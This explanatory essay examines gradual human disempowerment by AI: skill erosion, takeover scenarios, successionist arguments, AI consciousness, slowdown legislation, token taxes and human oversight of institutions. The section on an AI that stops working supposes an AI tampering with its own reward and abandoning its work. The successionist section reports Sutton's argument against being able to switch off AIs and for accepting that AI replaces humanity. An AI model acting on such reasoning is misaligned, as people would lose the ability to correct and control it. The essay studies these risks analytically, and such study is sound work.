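Early failures can help people even then. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth. Lo and Zhao show one simulation that went well, in which AI failed five times during the first human generation, and one that went badly, in which it failed only once in that period. But the model assumes that selfish AI activity reduces human population growth, and Lo and Zhao don't treat their thresholds as forecasts.

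### How a profession forgets its work

Hiring decisions could make skills disappear much faster. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a process that starts with "capability masking", in which managers see good AI output and conclude that they no longer need the people who used to produce it. They stop hiring beginners, and "capability erosion" follows as experienced workers leave with nobody trained to replace them.

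In a hypothetical profession with 40,000 members and 40-year careers, 1,000 people start and 1,000 retire each year. If employers stop hiring for ten years, 30,000 people remain, and AI may easily do the work of the missing 10,000. After 20 years only half are left, the youngest of them in middle age, and after 40 years nobody is left. If employers started hiring again in year 20, no new recruit would have ten years' experience until year 30.

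Rohde compares this to US federal agencies that still run important systems in old programming languages such as COBOL and struggle to find specialists to maintain them. The agencies have this trouble even though they can pay people to learn COBOL. After a breakdown, finding specialists could be harder still, because money might be worthless and the teachers might be dead.

Rohde offers no new data, and some of the evidence is out of date. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. Today's models are far better, so the trial doesn't show that companies are wrong to trust AI with code now. But better AI doesn't remove the danger of erosion, because a company whose AI can do the work has even less reason to train beginners.

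Rohde accepts that AI can support skilled workers, and cites industry studies in which it improved their output. AI could also be used to train more nurses and electricians. If they regularly practised without it, the country would be better prepared for a breakdown than it is now.

### If the AI stopped

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) suggests that a fully automated economy could also fail because the AI running it stopped working. The AI might change its own software so that it received its reward without doing any work, or it might switch itself off because it expected a future worse than nothing according to its goals. By then, it would have replaced ordinary machines with equipment that people couldn't operate or repair. People would have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps with primitive technology and amid widespread violence. The paper leaves open whether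 this would threaten humanity's survival.

Much would depend on when the AI stopped working. If it stopped soon after taking over, millions of people would still remember how to do their old jobs. If it stopped 40 years later, almost nobody would, and cities might run out of food long before people learned to farm.

In other respects, recovery could be easier than under an AI that kept working. People could again use the land and energy the AI had used, and it could no longer enforce its rules. They could also take apart its factories for materials. They would therefore have two of the four things recovery requires, but they might lack the skills to use them, and many might not survive the first winter.

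This possibility affects Growiec and Prettner's formula for the probability of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all human work arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it takes over the main decisions. p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ is the probability that, if they don't, it can't correct its goals when something later goes wrong. If all four are 50%, the probability of doom is about 19%, and a third of that comes from p₄. Growiec and Prettner count an AI that stops working as part of p₄, though they admit people might survive it. The formula therefore overstates the risk to the extent that people could recover.

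### Does powerful AI mean powerless people?

Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI could gain power without people losing it, because "power" has two meanings. "Power-to" is the ability to do things, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can do more too. "Power-over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and when it is illegitimate, somebody always loses. The usual arguments that AI will seek power concern power-to, so they don't by themselves show that people will end up powerless.

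The philosopher Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain a great deal of power and don't care about human flourishing, then considers what people could lose. Under domination, AI exercises illegitimate control over people. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives because they lack, for example, food, shelter or friends. Under disenfranchisement, humanity has no influence over where civilisation is going.

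Domination requires a fairly narrow range of AI ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. The AI has to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Force must also serve the AI better than trade, which it might not if people could fight back with whatever AI they still controlled.

An AI with unlimited ambitions might take people's farmland even if it neither needed nor feared them. That would threaten recovery more than domination would, because people can't grow food on land they have lost. But an AI with modest goals would need only modest resources, and Bales considers the evidence for unlimited ambitions speculative. He also mentions that many modest systems could together use up what people need, but he sets this case aside, although it is the one closest to gradual disempowerment.

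Bales imagines a future in which people run most of the Earth and live well, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Nobody is hungry or afraid, but humanity has a say in almost nothing that happens. If people could never regain their influence, Sienicki and Sienicki's definition would count this as permanent disempowerment, even though they might live better than most people do today. Bales isn't sure the term fits, and thinks that depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is a good one.

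### Could worthy successors make up for the loss?

Some writers think the outcome might be good enough to justify the end of human rule. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, treats AI in *The future of AI* as an inevitable stage in the universe's development and urges people to welcome it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which he compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essay's writer asked how he would feel if AIs decided to wipe out humanity,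 Sutton said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants people to decide what would make a worthy successor to humanity. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he interviews Sutton for a podcast series on how to define and create one. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Faggella told the Journal that moral value won't always belong to creatures with "opposable thumbs". People with such views are often called successionists. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), citing Faggella, notes that some of them explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but still accept that digital beings may replace humanity.

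The case for accepting AI succession depends on the idea that a life has value because of what a mind can experience, understand or create, whatever species it belongs to. If AIs had richer lives than people and there were vastly more of them, it would be hard to explain why humans should rule forever, except that humans would prefer it. This argument doesn't depend on Sutton's belief that succession is inevitable, since an inevitable outcome can still be terrible.

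Doubts about whether AIs would be conscious don't defeat this argument if a future full of conscious AIs would be valuable enough. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's future is worth 1 unit and a future full of conscious AIs is worth 1,000. Even if the AIs have only a 10% chance of being conscious, the expected value of their future is 100 units. Someone who judges futures only by expected total welfare would choose the AIs.

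But the same sums give almost no reason to get rid of people. In Bales's galaxy, the AIs could leave the Earth to humans and give up only a minute fraction of their resources. The sums also give a reason to wait. If the AI future lasted a million years, waiting a century to find out whether AIs were conscious would use up about 0.01% of it, which is very little to give up to avoid a 90% chance of creating a future with no conscious life.

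Opponents reject adding up welfare in this way. Living people have homes, plans and children, and hardly any of them have agreed to give up their place to an AI. Parents may be proud of a daughter who surpasses them, but they don't expect her to take their house and let them starve. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism in response to the successionists. It describes a symposium on worthy successors at which Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish.

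Sutton has a reasonable answer to Carson, because a conscious AI would be more than a tool and could have interests of its own. But his comparison with children leaves out the decision to have a child. Bales makes a similar distinction in a footnote. If people and AIs already shared a society, and the AIs had moral status and outnumbered people, it might be just for the AIs to have most of the influence. It doesn't follow that people should create such a society.

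Futurism accuses successionists of treating humanity as expendable while assuming that conscious beings matter. Someone can value conscious minds without believing that any particular species must survive, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other. But a successionist who took the value of conscious minds seriously would have to protect living people, who are conscious too.

### What would matter about AI minds

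Whether the AIs are conscious would matter most. If they feel nothing, a galaxy full of them would be no better for anyone than Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules. Most of the experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that computers could in principle have subjective experience. They saw no obvious barrier to it and said it seems parochial to assume that only biological material can produce it. Sceptics replied that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule it out. Neither view is enough to tell whether any particular AI is conscious. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

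Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals. A million copies of one model might be a million citizens or something more like a single mind, which would affect how much their welfare counts and how many votes they should have. He adds that an AI with almost any goal would study physics, because physics is useful, but that art and music might not survive. An AI civilisation could therefore excel at science and still lack much of what people would hope to pass on.

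It would also matter whether AIs could say truthfully how they were being treated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests requiring that sentient AIs be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and ask to leave their situation. Developers could train an AI to say it was content, so its reports alone would be weak evidence of how it was being treated.

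Like Salib and Goldstein's work, the same work presents a case for giving AIs property and contract rights, and even for letting them sue humans, but it warns that some rights could make it easier for AIs to take over legitimately. Evidence that AIs were conscious would strengthen the case for those rights. People might then lose power sooner, though at least the AIs gaining it would have lives of value.

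## What could keep human institutions working?

Keeping institutions working and accountable to people would be easier than rebuilding them after a breakdown or taking them back from an automated government. Proposals range from slower AI development to new taxes and better-run public offices. Most need the consent of someone who benefits from the present arrangement.

### Slower development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. Their reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that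 every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem.

Slower AI development would help institutions only if they used the extra time. The invented benefits office would have had no backlog if filings had doubled a year later and its new system had still arrived on time. But a slowdown would not remove the chatbots people already have, which were enough to cause the surge in self-represented lawsuits. It would help more with problems that AI would have to be stronger to cause, such as falling wages.

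Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that safety work needed time to catch up with AI's abilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of self-improvement and the pace of AI progress.

Under the speed limit described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the AI could work. The wait wouldn't limit the size of each improvement, so Amodei also wants the agency to block models above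 certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a related proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman's preferred measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

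perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model always gave the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity would be 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity has little to do with institutions, since a model well within the limit could still replace most of a ministry's staff.

### The bills before Congress

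Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main rule | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None directly |
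| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing a model | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |

None of these had become law by 4 December. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November, in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect 18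 months after it passed, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the AI industry back, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Public opinion may help, since a September poll reported in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But lawmakers don't yet agree on what a final bill should include.

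For now, federal policy rests mostly on a voluntary accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed with Trump in September. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given the companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Some states have gone further. Tam notes in *United States* that California already makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

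### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. In Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that small firms can't absorb the fixed costs of regulation the way large laboratories can. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for instance, it would take 0.01% of the income of a company earning $50 billion, but half the income of a start-up earning $10 million.

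Amodei says his proposed rules should apply only to the companies building the most advanced models. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks replies that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to start at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, although the leading models use about 100 times as many. A start-up that adapted someone else's model might then face all the rules. If the lobbyists do want that threshold, Sacks's objection is a good one, but Congress could answer it by setting a higher threshold. Some safety advocates would oppose that because people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

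Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous model's release. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that audits will have much effect unless somebody decides what a company must prove and who judges the proof. He adds that AI companies promised outside evaluators the same access as employees but haven't fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

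Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Europe's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December, so there will soon be some evidence about how well this works. Liability suits harms with a clear victim, such as a patient injured by bad advice, but is poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, because nobody can sue over a slight loss of influence that everyone shares. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

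The other common objection is that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a full pause. He wants to combine regulation with stricter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he supports three bills on the subject. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for a short delay, but over several years Chinese companies could make more of their own discoveries, so a lasting slowdown would probably need China's agreement.

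Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would do the most to keep institutions from depending on such systems, but it would also give up any medical and scientific advances the systems might have produced. Without a law, companies have taken small steps on their own. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

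### How a token tax would work

Extra time wouldn't replace the taxes people pay on their wages. Lucas Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε describes how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 1 and capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, the maximum falls from 37.5% of GDP to about 17%, and raising income tax can't make up the difference.

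The three researchers suggest taxing AI companies' sales of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process and generate. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill. If a customer in Argentina spent $100 on a chatbot and the rate was 10%, the AI company would owe Argentina $10, even if the model ran on computers in Texas. Countries without their own AI companies would therefore get some revenue, and companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their computers. Small AI companies would be exempt.

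The cloud company that ran the model would count the tokens and report the tax, because an AI company could underreport its tokens or hide the ones a model uses while reasoning. The cloud company would first try to verify the count from outside. If it couldn't, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway has done with oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the AI company's own systems. The researchers admit that only the audits would work today, because the other two methods have unsolved technical problems.

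A business could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own machines, and detecting this might require an international register of advanced chips. The United States might also retaliate against countries that impose the tax, since it threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services. The researchers therefore recommend that a group of countries act together.

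A more basic problem is that the proposal taxes only final consumers, so as not to discourage investment. An insurer that replaced 500 clerks with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used, so the tax would miss much of the automation that was reducing wages. Suppose AI companies sold $500 billion of tokens a year, a fifth of them to consumers. A 10% tax would raise $10 billion, while the US federal government collects more than $5 trillion. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, the tax on each token would also fall whenever the price did, although the researchers say that token taxes would hold steady as computing became more efficient.

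### Shared ownership of AI

A government could instead own part of the AI industry through a public fund. The researchers mention such funds as a possible supplement to a token tax. In the earlier tax example, owners of capital received 160 of the economy's 200 units of income. A fund with a quarter of that capital would receive 40, more than the 36 the government collected in tax. It would earn money from AI that replaced clerks as well as from consumer chatbots, without anyone having to count tokens.

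A fund would struggle to acquire a quarter of the AI companies' shares. Buying them would be enormously expensive, and existing owners would fight a law that made companies hand them over. The fund would also earn little if competition kept the companies' profits low, whereas a token tax would raise money even from companies that made a loss. The fund and the tax would therefore work better together than separately.

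Neither would be safe if voters lost their influence. Irwin, Wu and Barez warn that governments funded by AI revenue could neglect their citizens, as some oil states do, and want the tax in place before that happens. (They exaggerate when they include Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty.) But a later government could keep the tax and stop spending the revenue on the public. Taxing consumers gives a government a small reason to care whether people have money to spend, but that reason is weak if the government supplies the money.

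Alaska's public oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment, and the state supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to it. Alaskans could at least vote the governor out. Giving shares directly to individuals would make them harder to take back, since the government would have to seize private property. But people who need cash may sell, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Millidge argues that even those who kept their shares might have no real control over the companies.

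### Estonia's digital state

Money and time help an overloaded office only if it can use them well. Estonia is a good example of fast public administration. Since 2001, its agencies have exchanged data through a system called X-Road. Each agency keeps its own database and answers encrypted requests from the others, and the system records every request. Most people do their taxes in minutes by checking a form the tax office has already filled in. When parents register a birth, the state works out which family benefits they qualify for and offers them. Just over half the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online.

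Automatic family benefits matter most for overload, because AI can't flood the office with applications if nobody has to apply. But this works only when the state already has the relevant facts, such as a child's date of birth. It wouldn't work for discrimination claims, because the state doesn't already know whether an employer discriminated against someone.

Estonia has also had serious failures. In 2007 attackers flooded government, bank and newspaper websites with traffic. A team of computer scientists concluded in 2014 that a capable attacker could alter online votes, although Estonian officials disagreed. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, and the government had to suspend the cards until their owners updated them. A hacker downloaded nearly 300,000 identity photos from a state database in 2021.

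Estonia keeps backup copies of important databases in Luxembourg, and people who have voted online can cancel that vote by voting on paper. For many of their records, citizens can also see which officials have looked at them, and this helps keep the state responsive. The technology alone doesn't protect people, because a despotic government could use the same connected databases to watch everyone.

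Larger countries may find Estonia hard to copy. It built its systems after regaining independence in 1991, when it had few old computers to replace. In the United States, federal, state and local agencies would all have to cooperate. Estonia's example also does not show whether AI can make difficult decisions, because most of its services use ordinary software that applies fixed rules. Its justice ministry has denied widely repeated reports that it was building a robot judge.

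### Human review and limits on filings

Bullock and colleagues recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. The time reviewers have for each decision depends on how many they must review. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and has ten reviewers. If they check every claim, they have less than five minutes for each. If AI can approve claims by itself and people review only those that look likely to fail, say a fifth, they have 24 minutes for each. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, but nobody would be refused a benefit without a human decision.

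European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have serious effects on them. This right can offer almost no protection if an official approves whatever the software suggests. An agency could test for this by secretly adding 100 wrong decisions to its reviewers' work. If the reviewers caught only five, their approval would mean very little. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to their X-ray screens.

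Limits on filings could protect the time these reviewers need. STOC's cap on papers per author would be too harsh for a court, where one person may have several genuine claims. Courts could instead limit the number of motions or pages in each case. That would reduce the extra paperwork AI has brought and, unlike a high fee, wouldn't stop poor people from suing. Judges would need to allow exceptions for complicated cases, and lawyers who bill by the hour would probably object.

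### Measuring and protecting human influence

All this could make institutions faster without making them more responsive. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure responsiveness by comparing nearly 1,800 proposed US policies with what ordinary and wealthy Americans wanted. They concluded that ordinary people had little independent influence. Other researchers dispute this, partly because ordinary and wealthy Americans usually agreed. Repeating the comparison every few years could still show whether public opinion mattered less as AI spread, but it would be slow to detect a change because each study needs hundreds of policy decisions.

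Governments could track warning signs such as how much of their revenue comes from people's work and how long each ministry could operate without AI. But officials might manipulate the numbers. A ministry with a target for the number of decisions made by people could meet it by having staff click through thousands of trivial ones, so surprise tests would be more useful than targets.

Laws could also reserve certain decisions for people. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could accept that because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. They would find it much harder to agree on AI in tax offices or factories, where automation brings an advantage. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact under which humans always control AI, and Axios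 reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports the idea. A pact that broad would need precise rules before anyone could tell whether a country had broken it.

A more modest law could make every transfer of authority to AI expire after, say, five years unless the legislature renewed it. Agencies would have to keep paying enough trained staff to take the work back, because without them the legislature would have no choice but to renew.

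Kulveit and colleagues wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they described. They suggested measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening democratic institutions, and doing more research on how whole societies stay aligned with human interests. They did not present these directions for work as a solution.

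Later plans are more detailed. Drago and Laine want to prevent AI disasters without concentrating power, spread AI that makes ordinary people more useful, and strengthen democracy against the intelligence curse. Their plan fits the problem best because it tries to preserve people's economic value as well as their income. But it depends on companies choosing to build AI that helps workers even where replacing them would be cheaper. Lifland and colleagues' *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes international control over the pace of AI, though they now think it may be better to start with American regulation. Slower progress would keep people economically necessary for longer. None of these plans has a convincing way to make a government keep listening to people once it no longer needs their work, taxes or soldiers.
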